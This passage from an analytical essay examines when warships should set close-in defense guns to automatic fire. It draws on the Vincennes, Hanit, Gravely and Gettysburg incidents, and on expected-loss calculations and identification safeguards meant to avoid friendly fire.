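The airliner's equipment answered IFF queries with its correct civilian code throughout the flight. But one operator on Vincennes also saw a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. The operator had left the query aimed at the airport for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away, so the military code may well have come from an aircraft on the ground there. The operator announced an F-14, and the label spread around the combat information center. One officer called out that it might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised his hand to show that he had heard.

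Rogers told the force commander that he intended to fire at 20 nautical miles (37 km) unless the aircraft turned away. The commander agreed but told him to warn the aircraft first. Nobody answered the warnings. The inquiry thought the airliner's pilot was probably too busy with the climb and air traffic control to monitor the civilian distress frequency. At 20 miles Rogers decided to wait, partly because the crew had detected no radar signals from the aircraft.

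When the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles (28 km) away, a sailor began to report that it was descending, but the ship's recorded radar data show that it was climbing the whole time. Rogers's large displays could not show altitude, and his attention was on the gunboats, so he relied on what people told him. His senior air-defense adviser had the correct altitude on a readout but passed on the sailor's report without checking it. Navy medical specialists later suggested that the sailor, already convinced that the aircraft was an F-14, had unconsciously distorted the data to fit that belief.

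Vincennes fired two missiles when the aircraft was 10 nautical miles (19 km) away. They hit it at 8 nautical miles (15 km), killing all 290 people on board. Rogers had decided to fire about 3 minutes and 40 seconds after he first learned of a possible threat.

The inquiry also recorded that one of the ship's two close-in guns was out of action and the other was in "AAW AUTO" mode with "hold fire" on. AAW stands for anti-air warfare, so the gun was probably searching for and tracking targets by itself while a separate setting kept it from firing. This is rare evidence of how a crew in the Gulf set a close-in gun a little over a year after Stark. The gun was closer to firing than Stark's had been, but apparently a person still had to release it, even during a gunfight.

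This setting also complicates Cole's claim that the Navy began to require automatic mode in combat zones, because a crew could have obeyed such an order and still kept the gun from firing. The airliner never came within range of either gun, so neither played a part in the shootdown.

### How far the new rules were to blame

The best evidence that the new rules contributed to Rogers's decision comes from the officers who defended him. Investigators listed the attack on Stark among the main reasons for the decision. Crowe wrote that arriving crews had been firmly told of their duty to defend themselves "in a forehanded manner", meaning before an attacker could strike.

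Crowe also argued that the false F-14 label made little difference, because Rogers would have had to treat any possibly hostile aircraft the same way. He meant this to excuse the mistake, but it makes the rules look more important. If he was right, a captain under the 1988 rules could feel bound to shoot at an unidentified aircraft that kept approaching and did not reply.

The strongest opposing evidence comes from USS Sides, a frigate in the same force as Vincennes that was about 18 nautical miles (33 km) away and tracking the same aircraft. Its captain judged that the aircraft was not a threat because it would not pass close to his ship, the crew had detected no radar signals from it, F-14s had little ability to attack ships, and earlier flights had been harmless. Some of his crew had already recognized it as an airliner.

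The two captains presumably had the same rules, so the rules alone did not make firing inevitable. But the comparison is not quite fair to Rogers, because nobody was shooting at Sides and the aircraft was heading toward Vincennes.

The false reports also weaken the case against the rules. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal in Rogers's decision to fire. Crowe thought it unlikely that this one report was decisive. Crist's view seems more plausible, since Rogers had already held fire once at 20 miles and needed a reason to change his mind. The inquiry concluded that he might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's computers.

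A captain who believed those reports could probably have justified firing under the older rules too. The new rules and the memory of Stark most likely made Rogers quicker to fire when in doubt. But the gunfight and the false reports seem to have mattered more, because without them he would have had more time and better information.

The April 1988 rule change may have had an indirect effect. A commander had sent Vincennes north to investigate a report that gunboats were preparing to attack a merchant ship, and American ships now had more authority to prevent such attacks. But Rogers justified his attack on the boats on the grounds that they had fired on his helicopter, and the older rules would have allowed him to attack for that reason.

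The inquiry found that Rogers had acted within the rules and recommended no change to them. This finding deserves only moderate weight, because American officers were judging their own side and had no access to Iranian evidence such as the flight recorder. The inquiry's timeline is more trustworthy, because it is based on recordings that contradict the crew's testimony.

Crist sent the air-defense adviser a letter of censure for not checking his information, but Crowe recommended withdrawing it and the Secretary of Defense agreed. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, Iran accused the United States of shooting down the airliner deliberately. The United States denied this, apologized and offered to compensate the victims' families.

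### INS Hanit, July 2006

On the evening of 14 July 2006, during Israel's war with Hezbollah, a missile fired from the shore hit the stern of the Israeli warship INS Hanit as it patrolled about 16 km off Beirut. Four sailors died. The ship was well equipped to stop such an attack, with 64 Barak anti-missile missiles, a Phalanx gun, jammers, and more decoys for its size than any other warship, according to an article for the U.S. Naval Institute.

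Israel's navy gave its first explanation the next day. According to Ynetnews, the navy had not known of any missile threat in the area. Hanit had a system that could automatically intercept any approaching missile or aircraft, but the navy had left it off because many Israeli aircraft were flying nearby. Navy sources said they would have turned it on if they had known that Hezbollah had such missiles.

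This is close to Captain Brindel's reason for keeping Stark's gun out of automatic, and on these facts it was a reasonable choice. If the enemy has no missiles, an automatic defense can do little except endanger friends. But the navy was wrong to believe the enemy had none.

An inquiry led by Nir Maor, a reserve brigadier general, at first supported this account. It blamed military intelligence for not discovering the missiles and advised against punishing the ship's senior officers, according to UPI's *Israel Probes Naval Missile Defense Failure* (2006). Military intelligence replied that it had told the navy about the missiles three years earlier. The chief of staff, Dan Halutz, was not satisfied and asked for more work.

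A later Israeli investigation blamed failures aboard the ship. The Washington Examiner's *Don't Blame the Ship* cites a Defense News report that an electronic warfare officer had switched active defense systems to standby without telling the captain. The U.S. Naval Institute's article instead suggests that the captain had "apparently" turned off some automated systems because of the Israeli aircraft.

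These accounts agree that some defenses were not active but disagree about who decided this and who knew. Both may be partly right if the navy generally kept automatic defenses off near its own aircraft and the officer followed that practice without reporting it. The later account is better evidence about the captain, because by then investigators had time to question the crew, though it is brief and second-hand. If it is right, the captain never weighed the danger to the ship against the danger to the aircraft, because he did not know that anyone had made the choice.

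Putting the close-in gun in automatic would probably not have saved Hanit. *Attack on INS Hanit*, Carlson's private analysis of photographs of the damage, concludes that the missile came from directly behind the ship, where the superstructure blocked the Phalanx's view. Stark's gun had a similar problem with missiles from near the bow. Carlson thinks Hanit's Barak missiles would have had a brief chance to intercept, but only in automatic mode, which the crew had not selected.

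The crew could hardly have switched modes after the launch, because nobody seems to have seen the missile coming. According to Ynetnews, they were preparing for Sabbath dinner when they heard a blast, and for the first few minutes it was unclear what had hit them. At the speed Carlson gives, the missile would have covered 16 km in slightly less than a minute, which in principle is longer than the 20 seconds or so that a crew may need to bring a gun out of standby.

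### USS Gravely, January 2024

The destroyer USS Gravely is the only one of the four ships whose close-in gun is known to have fired. On 30 January 2024, its Phalanx destroyed an anti-ship missile that the Houthis, an Iran-backed movement in Yemen, had launched in the Red Sea area. The missile had come within a nautical mile (1.9 km) of the ship, according to *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (Ziezulewicz, 2024).

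The crew had good reason to expect an attack, because the Houthis had launched dozens of drones and missiles at merchant ships and warships since the previous October. Unlike Hanit's captain, who had to guess, a captain there knew the enemy had anti-ship missiles.

It is unclear whether the gun was in automatic or manual, or who chose the mode. A destroyer carries several weapons that can stop a missile much farther away, and a senior defense official would not tell Ziezulewicz why the crew had used the gun. The other weapons may have missed, or the crew may have noticed the missile late.

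The distance still gives some idea of how ready the gun must have been. A missile one nautical mile away is about six seconds from impact at 300 metres per second, and less than three at 700. The crew could not have started to bring the gun out of standby that late, so either it was already in manual or automatic when the missile appeared, or someone changed its mode well before the missile came so close.

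The Gravely case is therefore good evidence for having the gun ready before the last few seconds, but weak evidence for automatic mode. An alert operator with permission to fire might have done the same in manual mode, at least against a subsonic missile.

### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

The crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired missiles at two American fighters in the Red Sea on 22 December 2024, mistaking them for Houthi cruise missiles. The first missile destroyed an F/A-18 Super Hornet seconds after its two crew members ejected. The second, fired about a minute later, passed within one or two plane lengths of the other fighter. Neither aircrew was seriously injured. The ship's crew also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

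Gettysburg commanded air defense for the group of ships around the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. Its crew knew the threat was real, since the Houthis had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times in a little over a year. That night American aircraft had struck targets in Yemen, and the Houthis responded sooner than expected with drones and cruise missiles. Commanders reassigned some of the returning jets to defend the ships. Gettysburg's commander, Captain Justin Hodges, was surprised by the change and called his superiors to object.

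The two jets the cruiser later shot at were still in the air, waiting to land on the carrier, but observers on the cruiser believed all the friendly aircraft had landed. The crew's system had labeled the jets "unknown" instead of "friendly".

Several systems that should have corrected the mistake were working badly. Link 16, a data network that shares the positions of friendly ships and aircraft, had failed for about three hours that evening. The IFF equipment had been unreliable for weeks. The War Zone reports that the ship had also reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and that a radar plane overhead was having trouble with its radar.

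The watch in the combat information center changed while the jets were returning, according to The Washington Times (2025). The new operators did not know that the IFF equipment was faulty. They could therefore take the lack of a friendly reply as a sign that the aircraft was hostile, when the equipment may only have failed.

*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, a Station HYPO blog post about the case, describes another safeguard, an automatic query that the ship's missile system sends to a target before launch. The system will not fire if it receives a valid friendly answer. If the post is accurate, this safeguard depended on the same kind of signal that had been failing. The basic Phalanx does not have even this protection.

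The people involved were also slow to stop the firing. Someone on a radio circuit called, "Stop shooting at us." The officer in charge of the strike group's watch gave no order to stop for almost five minutes, although only an immediate order could have prevented the second launch. Gettysburg's crew ignored or did not hear other calls to cease fire.

U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the mistake to too little joint training, poor cohesion across the group and a lack on the cruiser of "forceful backup", the practice of subordinates speaking up when they think a senior officer is wrong. Gettysburg had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days.

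Investigators put most of the blame on Hodges, calling his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" (Breaking Defense, *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG*, 2025). They also faulted people throughout the chain of command for missing warning signs and relying too heavily on what the ship's technology showed them. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander who signed off on the investigation, wrote that he had failed to assess how much risk had built up in the group.

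Hodges left his post in January 2025. The Navy has not published its disciplinary decisions, and it blacked out many of the investigation's conclusions. Navy officials told The War Zone that the IFF fault also affected other ships, and that the service had spent more than $55 million correcting problems in the Aegis system.

The verdict on Hodges was much harsher than the one on Rogers, partly because investigators judged Hodges against all the information available to him, while the Vincennes inquiry judged Rogers mainly on what his crew had told him. Rogers would have looked worse by the standard used for Hodges, because the computers on the Vincennes showed a climbing aircraft with a civilian code.

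The two crews also failed in nearly opposite ways. The Vincennes crew had accurate radar data but misread it or did not check it. The Gettysburg crew trusted equipment that was giving them incomplete or wrong information. A general instruction to trust the machines more would have helped on Vincennes but done harm on Gettysburg.

### What the cases share

Hanit's captain and Gettysburg's new watch seem to have misjudged the state of their ships' equipment, much as Stark's captain misjudged his crew's alertness. A crew needs to know which safeguards are working as well as which weapons are ready.

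The crews of Vincennes and Gettysburg were right to have weapons ready, since both faced real attacks on the days of the shootdowns. Their mistake was deciding to fire. Hanit's defenses, by contrast, were not ready to fire at anything. The two shootdowns are therefore not arguments for keeping weapons in standby.

Four cases cannot show how often either mistake happens, since crews who kept their weapons ready and shot at nothing rarely make the news.

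The Vincennes and Gettysburg cases also involved long-range missiles fired on human orders, so they provide no direct evidence of what a close-in gun would do in automatic. But like the loss of the A-6 to Yūgiri's gun, they show that a human decision does not always protect friendly or civilian aircraft. Rogers did not discover his mistake in the several minutes he had, and an operator with a close-in gun in manual may have only two seconds.

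## When is automatic the better choice?

Automatic is the better choice when it will probably save more lives on the ship than it takes among friendly forces. That is unlikely when many friendly aircraft are close by and there is no particular reason to expect an attack. A specific warning can reverse this, so a crew usually does better to change the gun's mode as the threat changes than to leave it in one mode.

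### The comparison

Automatic has the lower expected loss when:

possibly hostile passes × chance that each attacks × added chance of stopping the attack × loss if the ship is hit

is greater than

friendly passes × added chance of mistaken fire per pass × loss if a friend is hit

The terms mean the following:

- A possibly hostile pass is a flight by an aircraft that could attack the ship and comes close enough to do so.
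- The chance that each attacks is the share of those passes in which the pilot fires at the ship.
- The added chance of stopping the attack is how much likelier the ship is to escape a hit with the gun in automatic than in the mode the crew would otherwise use.
- A friendly pass is a flight by a friendly aircraft within the gun's range.
- The added chance of mistaken fire is how much likelier the gun is to shoot at that aircraft in automatic than in the other mode.
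- The two losses can be in any unit, as long as it is the same for both. Deaths are the simplest.

Both "added" terms depend on which mode automatic is compared with. Automatic adds a lot of protection over standby, but much less over manual with an alert operator who has permission to fire at once, because that operator takes only about two seconds longer.

### A worked example from the Gulf

In the nine months before the attack on Stark, Iraq flew 330 missions of the same kind, according to the U.S. Naval Institute, and none attacked an American warship. Including the one that hit Stark, the chance of attack was one in 331, or about 0.3%.

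Apart from the 37 deaths on Stark, the other numbers are assumptions. Suppose that automatic mode adds 0.5 to the chance of stopping an attack, and that 20 friendly aircraft come within the gun's range for every Iraqi pass. Suppose also that any mistaken fire brings down the jet, which slightly overstates the danger of automatic mode, and kills the two people aboard.

For each Iraqi pass, automatic then saves 0.003 × 0.5 × 37 = 0.0555 lives on average. Over the same period it puts 20 × 2 = 40 friendly lives at risk. Automatic is therefore better only if it raises the chance of mistaken fire by less than 0.0555 / 40 ≈ 0.0014, or about 1 in 720, per friendly pass.

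The 0.3% is a crude estimate, mainly because the 330 missions were flights against shipping in general. Many probably never came near an American warship, and excluding those would raise the chance of attack per pass. The estimate also rests on a single event. Before 17 May there had been no attacks in 330 missions, and a standard rule of thumb for an event that has not yet happened puts the upper bound on its rate at three divided by the number of tries, here 0.9%. At that rate, the limit for mistaken fire would be about 1 in 240.

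The figure of 20 friendly passes matters just as much. It might suit a ship escorting an aircraft carrier, but it is probably much too high for Stark, which was alone on picket duty. With one friendly pass for each Iraqi one, the limit becomes 1 in 36.

*An Analysis of the Historical Effectiveness of Anti-Ship Cruise Missiles* (Schulte, 1994) collected the known combat firings of these weapons since 1967. Missiles hit 68% of the time when the target could have defended itself but did not, and 26% of the time when it did defend itself. Schulte put Stark in the first group. The difference of 42 percentage points is close to the assumed 0.5 and would move the limit to about 1 in 860. From 1982 on, however, the two rates were 63% and 45%, and a difference of 18 points would move the limit to 1 in 2,000.

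It is unclear in which direction these figures are misleading. The successful defenders mostly used decoys and jamming, which a crew can use with the gun in any mode, and Schulte found only one confirmed case of a ship shooting a missile down. But he noted that most of the guns and missiles used were fired manually, so his data provide little evidence about how an automatic gun would perform. Steven Wills of the Center for Maritime Strategy, a naval think tank, extended the count to March 2024 and found that no missile had hit a warship in the Red Sea campaign, but he thought there was still too little data for firm conclusions.

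The comparison depends on how often an automatic gun would fire on friends, which is also its weakest number because no navy has published a figure. A navy could measure it by flying friendly aircraft past a gun that tracks but cannot shoot. To be 95% confident that the chance was below 1 in 720, it would need about 2,200 passes without a mistake.

### How intelligence moves the answer

The limit rises and falls in proportion to the chance of attack. The table keeps every other assumption from the example.

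| What the crew believes | Chance that a pass is an attack | Automatic is better if mistaken fire is rarer than |
|---|---|---|
| Attack is ten times less likely than the record suggests | 0.03% | 1 in 7,200 per friendly pass |
| The record is a fair guide | 0.3% | 1 in 720 |
| Attack is ten times more likely | 3% | 1 in 72 |
| The pilot may attack any ship he finds | 12% | 1 in 18 |

The 12% comes from the same Iraqi campaign, in which 330 missions struck 40 ships. It is a rough estimate of how often a pilot who cannot tell a warship from a tanker would hit a ship. Stark's officers had heard about the danger from such pilots in their briefings.

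Intelligence can also change how many passes a ship expects. Stark had already received a warning of more Iraqi attack flights, and the U.S. Navy recorded two on the morning of the 17th. With reports like these, a ship can expect more Iraqi passes for each friendly one, though each pass is no more dangerous than before. If Iraqi passes doubled and friendly ones stayed the same, the limit would move from 1 in 720 to 1 in 360.

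A turn straight toward the ship is much stronger evidence of an attack. When Stark's attacker made this turn, the chance of attack was far above 0.3%, and there were no reports of friendly aircraft within the gun's range. Under almost any reasonable estimates, automatic would have been the better choice for the next few minutes.

### Thresholds and identification

Psychologists and engineers study this kind of problem as signal detection. Hanover College's teaching page *Signal Detection Theory* uses the example of a wartime radar operator who must decide whether dots on a screen are enemy aircraft. The operator can raise a correct alarm, miss a real attack, raise a false alarm, or correctly ignore stray dots.

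An operator who demands more evidence before raising the alarm will have fewer false alarms but miss more attacks. Similarly, raising the close-in gun's minimum target speed protects more friendly aircraft but may let a slow missile through. In an extreme case, an operator on the Stark had silenced the missile alarm because it went off too easily, so the crew could not hear it warn of a real missile either.

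Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake only by increasing the other. To reduce both, the crew needs better information about which aircraft are friendly.

Ralston (1999), in *Bayesian Sensor Fusion for Minimum-Cost I.D. Declaration*, calculated when a ship's crew should call an aircraft hostile. His hypothetical ship has four sources of identification: IFF, visual sighting, a sensor that recognizes aircraft types, and a shared data network. Together they can give 54 combinations of readings. For each combination, he calculated a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often a hostile aircraft would produce it than a friendly one. The crew should call an aircraft hostile only if that ratio exceeds a threshold, which depends on how many friends there are for each enemy and on how serious it would be to mistake a friend for an enemy or an enemy for a friend.

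With nine friends for every enemy, and a mistaken attack treated as worse than a missed enemy, the threshold was 81. The crew would then identify only 13% of enemies as hostile, but would mistake fewer than one friend in a thousand for an enemy. With 99 friends for every enemy, no combination of readings reached the threshold, so the best rule was never to fire.

Ralston invented the sensor accuracy and the costs, so his percentages do not describe any real ship. His method is sound, though, and the Gulf example has the same form. Automatic is justified there only if the gun is about 360 times as likely to stop an attack as to fire on a passing friend (0.5 divided by 1/720), which is a demanding standard for a gun that distinguishes contacts only by their motion.

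Ralston also showed how much it helps to identify aircraft better. He added another three mediocre sources of information, such as whether the aircraft was keeping to an agreed flight path. With the threshold set so that the crew recognized half the enemies, the share of friends they wrongly called hostile fell from about 1% to 0.2%. This works only if the sources fail independently.

### Changing the mode with the warning

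A fixed mode has to suit average conditions, which can differ greatly from those at any particular hour. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found this problem in the Army's Patriot missile batteries during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Crews ran the batteries largely on automatic, which would have suited heavy missile attacks, but they engaged only nine missiles in 30 days. Friendly aircraft flew 41,000 missions in that time, and Patriots fired on them in two incidents that killed three people. With about 60 batteries operating, there were millions of chances for a mistake, so even a tiny error rate was likely to kill someone.

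The Army has since adopted the opposite fixed rule. It no longer uses Patriot's automatic mode at all because of these accidents, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Army's Patriot Air and Missile Defense System* (2026). That is reasonable if requiring a human decision only slightly reduces the protection Patriot provides. It would be a worse rule for a close-in gun, which may have only a few seconds to fire.

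Switching to automatic only on warning can beat both. Suppose, in the Gulf example, that the added chance of mistaken fire is 1 in 1,000, and that a warning sign, such as a turn toward the ship, appears in 90% of attacks and 5% of harmless Iraqi passes. The next table gives the expected deaths over 331 Iraqi passes, one of them an attack, and 6,620 friendly ones, assuming the missile always hits if the gun is not in automatic.

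| Rule | Deaths on the ship | Deaths among friends | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never automatic | 37 | 0 | 37 |
| Always automatic | 19 | 13 | 32 |
| Automatic only after the sign | 20 | 1 | 21 |

The third rule keeps most of the protection, but exposes only about one friendly aircraft in 20 to the automatic gun.

This depends on the crew noticing the sign and changing the mode in time. If they do so in fewer than about a third of attacks, it is better to leave the gun in automatic all the time. Stark's watch noticed the turn late and left the gun in standby. A captain who plans to rely on warnings should test whether the watch responds to them in time, and lean toward automatic if the watch is tired, new or short-handed.

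The example also assumes that friendly aircraft are no more common than usual when the warning comes, but there may well be more of them, as on the night USS Gettysburg shot down an American jet. In that case the risk of attack and the risk of hitting a friendly aircraft are both higher, and the crew may be better off in manual with an operator who has permission to fire.

### Reliability and diplomacy

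The added chance of stopping an attack depends on how reliable the gun is. If the gun works seven times in ten, that chance falls from 0.5 to 0.35 and the limit tightens to about 1 in 1,030. If its field of fire is blocked, as Stark's may have been, the added chance is close to zero. Some faults could also make mistaken fire more likely, as may have happened on USS Jarrett.

Counting only deaths leaves out damage to the ship. The Navy's first estimate for repairing Stark was $142 million, give or take 40%, and Schulte notes that the ship was out of action for almost a year and a half. Including the repair bill and the time out of action would favor automatic, although a lost jet is expensive too.

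The example leaves out the risk of shooting down a harmless Iraqi aircraft, and the diplomatic damage from doing so would weaken the case for automatic. If the gun were as likely to fire on a harmless Iraqi jet as on a friendly one, that damage would have to be as bad as 40 deaths to halve the limit from 1 in 720 to 1 in 1,440. A government might think it was that bad, but a captain can hardly be expected to set the figure alone.

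Airliners would change the result even more. If all the friendly aircraft in the example carried 290 people, like the one USS Vincennes shot down, the limit would be about 1 in 100,000. Airliners seldom fly low enough to be within a close-in gun's range, but a ship near an airport has good reason to be careful.

### What captains expect to be blamed for

A captain may also weigh the two mistakes by what each would do to his career. In the example, a hit on the ship is 18.5 times as bad as the loss of a jet. A captain who expected the same punishment for either would treat them as equally bad, and would choose automatic only if the chance of mistaken fire were below about 1 in 13,000.

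Before the attack on Stark, captains in the Gulf probably expected more blame for shooting than for waiting. Their rules allowed them to defend themselves, but as the U.S. Naval Institute put it, authority "does not equal expectation." Harry Summers's claim that a captain who set his guns to automatic would have been derelict suggests that some military men also thought shooting would bring more blame.

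The Navy's later decisions give captains no clear guidance. The Navy reprimanded the captain of the Stark for failing to protect his ship, and a year later found that the captain of the Vincennes had acted within the rules when he shot down an airliner. Together, the two cases would encourage a captain to fire.

The Gettysburg case suggests the opposite, but not clearly, because the captain's departure may not have been a punishment. The Washington Times reports that he had completed a standard two-year tour, and the redacted investigation does not show whether the Navy fired him for cause. U.S. Fleet Forces Command has said only that it took "appropriate accountability actions".

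Public attention to friendly fire may add to the pressure against automatic. *Avoiding Fratricide*, a chapter of a 1993 report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, reports that friendly fire caused 24% of American combat deaths in the 1991 Gulf War. It argues that friendly fire matters relatively more as losses to the enemy fall. Its share of deaths does rise, but the number of friends killed may not have risen, and a captain who reacts to the share could accept too much risk from missiles.

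Superiors can reduce this problem by ordering the mode themselves when they know more than the captain about the threat and the friendly flights. They then share the blame if it goes wrong. If they leave the choice to the captain, they could say in advance that they will judge it by what the captain knew at the time, including how many friends were within range, rather than by the outcome.

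## Can a ship keep its gun ready and still protect its own aircraft?

A ship can usually keep its gun ready and still protect its own aircraft. The crew can keep the gun tracking all the time but let it fire automatically only on contacts that are fast, close and not returning a friendly identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, while pilots stay out of its range where possible. The main weakness is a friendly jet flying low and fast toward the ship when IFF is not working, because most of the safeguards would not distinguish it from a missile.

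Navies have published much more about the equipment than about flight procedures, so the case for the procedures rests mostly on geometry.

### Keeping aircraft out of range

If the gun opens fire at 4,000 yards (3.7 km), it should not fire at an aircraft that stays at least 4 km away, whatever mode the gun is in. A commander can therefore set a corridor, an agreed route for returning aircraft, that stays at least 4 km from every escort. A jet flying at 130 metres per second (about 250 knots) on a route that passes 2 km from a ship would spend about 47 seconds within 4,000 yards of it, but would never come within that range if the route passed 4 km away.

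Altitude can also keep an aircraft beyond that distance, for example when it crosses overhead at 4,000 metres, but only until it descends to land.

Corridors reduce mistaken fire without making the gun less ready. They fail when a pilot can't follow them, perhaps because the jet is damaged, short of fuel or chasing a drone toward the ships. An enemy may also use them. Whitely warns in *An Introduction to SSDS Concepts and Development* (2001) that an attacker can hide in local air traffic, so a crew that ignores everything in a corridor may miss a real attack.

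The gun's operator also needs to know which aircraft are due, when, and from what direction, so they can judge when to hold fire or use the override.

Information about which friendly aircraft are still in the air goes out of date quickly. Observers on USS Gettysburg thought all the friendly aircraft had landed when some were still flying. Escorts could check such a belief if the carrier regularly sent them a count of aircraft launched and landed. The Navy also has a code word for possible friendly fire, "Bittersweet", but Military Times (2025) reports that commanders saw the danger that night too late for the call to help.

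### Changing mode for a landing

A helicopter landing on its own ship has to enter the gun's range. At 40 metres per second (about 80 knots), it takes about 90 seconds to cover the last 4,000 yards. The crew could put the gun in manual for two minutes around each landing, then return it to automatic. With ten landings a day, the gun would be out of automatic for 20 minutes, or 1.4% of the time. Takeoffs are less of a problem because the gun discards contacts that are moving away, although a helicopter may have to turn back and approach the ship again.

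Manual is better than standby for this purpose, because an operator with permission to fire loses only about two seconds.

The crew may forget to switch the gun back after a landing. One remedy is to make this part of the landing routine, so that whoever reports the helicopter secure on deck also asks for the gun's earlier mode to be restored. A landing can weaken other defenses too. Gettysburg had reduced its main radar's coverage for its helicopter, and according to The War Zone the reduction lasted until shortly before the crew fired on the jets.

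### Neighboring ships and blocked sectors

Ships more than 5.5 km apart are beyond the longest range NavWeaps lists for the gun's rounds. But spreading out makes it harder for ships to protect one another with missiles, and an escort may need to stay close to a merchant ship. The commander can instead keep friendly ships off the bearings missiles are most likely to come from.

A firing cutout is a sector in which the gun is blocked from shooting. According to NavWeaps, the mount can turn about 150 degrees to either side, which leaves a blind sector of about 60 degrees. The ship's structure may block more.

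In principle, a crew could also block the sector around a friendly ship. A ship 200 metres long, seen from the side at 3.7 km, takes up about 3 degrees of the horizon. A 5-degree sector would cover it and block only 1.4% of all bearings.

A neighboring ship moving sideways at 10 metres per second relative to the gun will leave a fixed 5-degree no-fire sector in less than half a minute, so the combat system would have to move the sector with the ship. Even then, the gun could not stop a missile coming from that direction unless someone lifted the block.

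### Test firings

A captain who doubts that the gun works has less reason to accept the risks of automatic mode. NavWeaps cites a Navy database in which Phalanx's availability was 72% to 81% in the late 1990s. Regular test firings show whether the gun works and shoots accurately, so they mainly help the crew avoid missing a missile. They reveal little about whether the gun would avoid hitting friendly forces, because it is supposed to hit the target drone.

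Ordinary firing practice can also be dangerous, as the death aboard USS Iwo Jima showed. Whitely describes a safer arrangement for formal trials. In 1987 the Navy turned the retired destroyer USS Decatur into a test ship with weapons that engineers could operate by remote control. The Navy later used the ship for trials of Phalanx Block 1B.

### IFF and shared tracks

The basic gun cannot query an aircraft, but the ship's combat system can do so before it orders a weapon to fire. *SSDS Mk 2 Combat System Integration* (Thomas, Bailey and colleagues, 2001) describes these last-chance queries in the Ship Self-Defense System, which links a ship's sensors and short-range weapons. The paper covers the system's missiles, but the method would suit a gun too.

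A friendly aircraft may fail to answer a query because it is in a fade, an area where radio signals are weak. The system therefore tries to send at least three queries, spaced so that they do not all fall within one fade.

Suppose a friendly jet is in a fade 20% of the time. If all three queries fall within the same fade, the system still has a 20% chance of failing to identify the jet. If the queries are far enough apart to fail independently, the chance drops to 0.2³, or 0.8%. But spacing them out takes time, and a missile detected late may be too close to allow three queries.

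Extra queries do not help when the equipment is broken. Gettysburg's crew reported several IFF faults, according to The War Zone. Old replies stayed on the display, replies in a newer military code did not appear, and some replies did not match the radar tracks the ships shared. With that last fault, the crew may still see an unidentified aircraft even if the pilot's equipment answers correctly.

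Link 16, the network that shares friendly positions, offers a second way to recognize friends, but it is a good backup only if it still works when IFF fails. On Gettysburg, both had been unreliable for weeks, and Air Force Times reports that the strike group had done little about the IFF faults.

### The camera

Block 1B's infrared camera lets the operator check a target without relying on radio. It is most useful for helicopters and slow drones, which give the operator plenty of time to look. A contact flying at missile speed gives them about 18 seconds or less, which may be enough to recognize a jet, but haze or heavy rain could hide it.

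According to FAS, the Block 1B changes allow the gun to engage helicopters and slow aircraft. So although the camera helps the operator recognize a friendly helicopter, the same upgrade makes it easier for the gun to hit one.

### Letting the combat system control the gun

The earliest Phalanx guns, including the type on USS Stark, worked separately from the ship's self-defense system. NavWeaps reports that a later version, Block 1A, added a basic connection. In the Baseline 2C version that FAS describes, the ship's command system can control the gun's radar, mode and engagement rules, and send it targets.

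American aircraft carriers and amphibious ships use the Ship Self-Defense System, according to Bath (2020), while cruisers and most destroyers use Aegis. In September 2025 Kunstmann reported that Navy engineers were working to integrate Phalanx upgrades with Aegis.

With this connection, the ship can use a contact's identity and data from other sensors, as well as how the contact moves, to decide when the gun may fire. But errors in the ship's tactical picture can then also affect the gun.

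Norcutt (2001), in *Ship Self-Defense System Architecture*, explains that each part of the Ship Self-Defense System must keep working when information from another part is missing. This is valuable after battle damage, but it also means that losing IFF may not stop the weapons unless the crew's rules require it.

### Written rules for automatic fire

Crews control such a system with what the Navy calls doctrine statements. FAS's *MK-1 Ship Self Defense System* lists two kinds, identification and engagement. Broadly, an identification statement labels a track, for example as friendly or hostile, and an engagement statement specifies which tracks the system may fire on. Aegis crews also use stored rules, but the Navy has published less about them.

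Whitely gives the example of an invented attack on three amphibious ships. Earlier in the evening, the tactical action officers had entered rules based on the threat, their commander's instructions and the risk of the ships interfering with one another. An aircraft left the airline traffic, and its label changed from "assumed friendly" to "assumed hostile". When it launched missiles, the label became "positive hostile". The officers approved the first engagements themselves and used fully automatic fire for the last ones.

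The story explains the method well but is a poor test of it. Whitely has the nearby carrier stop flight operations before the attack begins, so the officers never have to distinguish a missile from a returning jet.

The following rule is also invented, and its numbers are not real Navy settings. The gun may fire automatically only if a contact meets every condition.

| Condition | Friendly helicopter | Sea-skimming missile |
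|---|---|---|
| Speed of at least 200 m/s | No, 40 m/s | Yes, 300 m/s |
| Heading to within 300 m of the ship | Yes | Yes |
| Closer than 4,000 yards | Yes | Yes |
| Not on the bearing of a friendly ship | Yes | Yes |
| No friendly answer to three IFF queries | No, it answers | Yes |
| Radar track reliable enough | Yes | Yes |
| Result | Operator decides | Gun fires |

The helicopter fails two conditions for automatic fire, and failing either one would prevent it. If the helicopter's IFF were broken, its low speed would still protect it.

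The missile comes over the horizon at 23 km, 77 seconds from impact. The system has about 65 seconds to confirm the track and send its queries before the missile reaches 4,000 yards, when the gun fires without an order. If the radar first detects the missile at 10,000 yards, the system has 18 seconds. Three queries four seconds apart would take eight of them. A missile at 700 metres per second would leave almost no time for anything but the queries.

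A returning jet is harder to protect because it can meet every condition of the rule if it flies low toward the ship at 230 metres per second (about 450 knots) with a broken IFF. Raising the minimum speed to 280 metres per second would protect the jet but would also exclude a missile flying at 270. Even with a good rule, the crew still needs flight procedures, such as a corridor that keeps the jet more than 4,000 yards from the ship.

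Safety also depends on how the rule treats unidentified contacts. A rule that allows fire on anything not marked friendly would not have protected the jets that Gettysburg's system had labeled "unknown". Requiring a hostile label before firing is safer for aircraft, but a missile launched from beyond the horizon may hit the ship before being labeled hostile.

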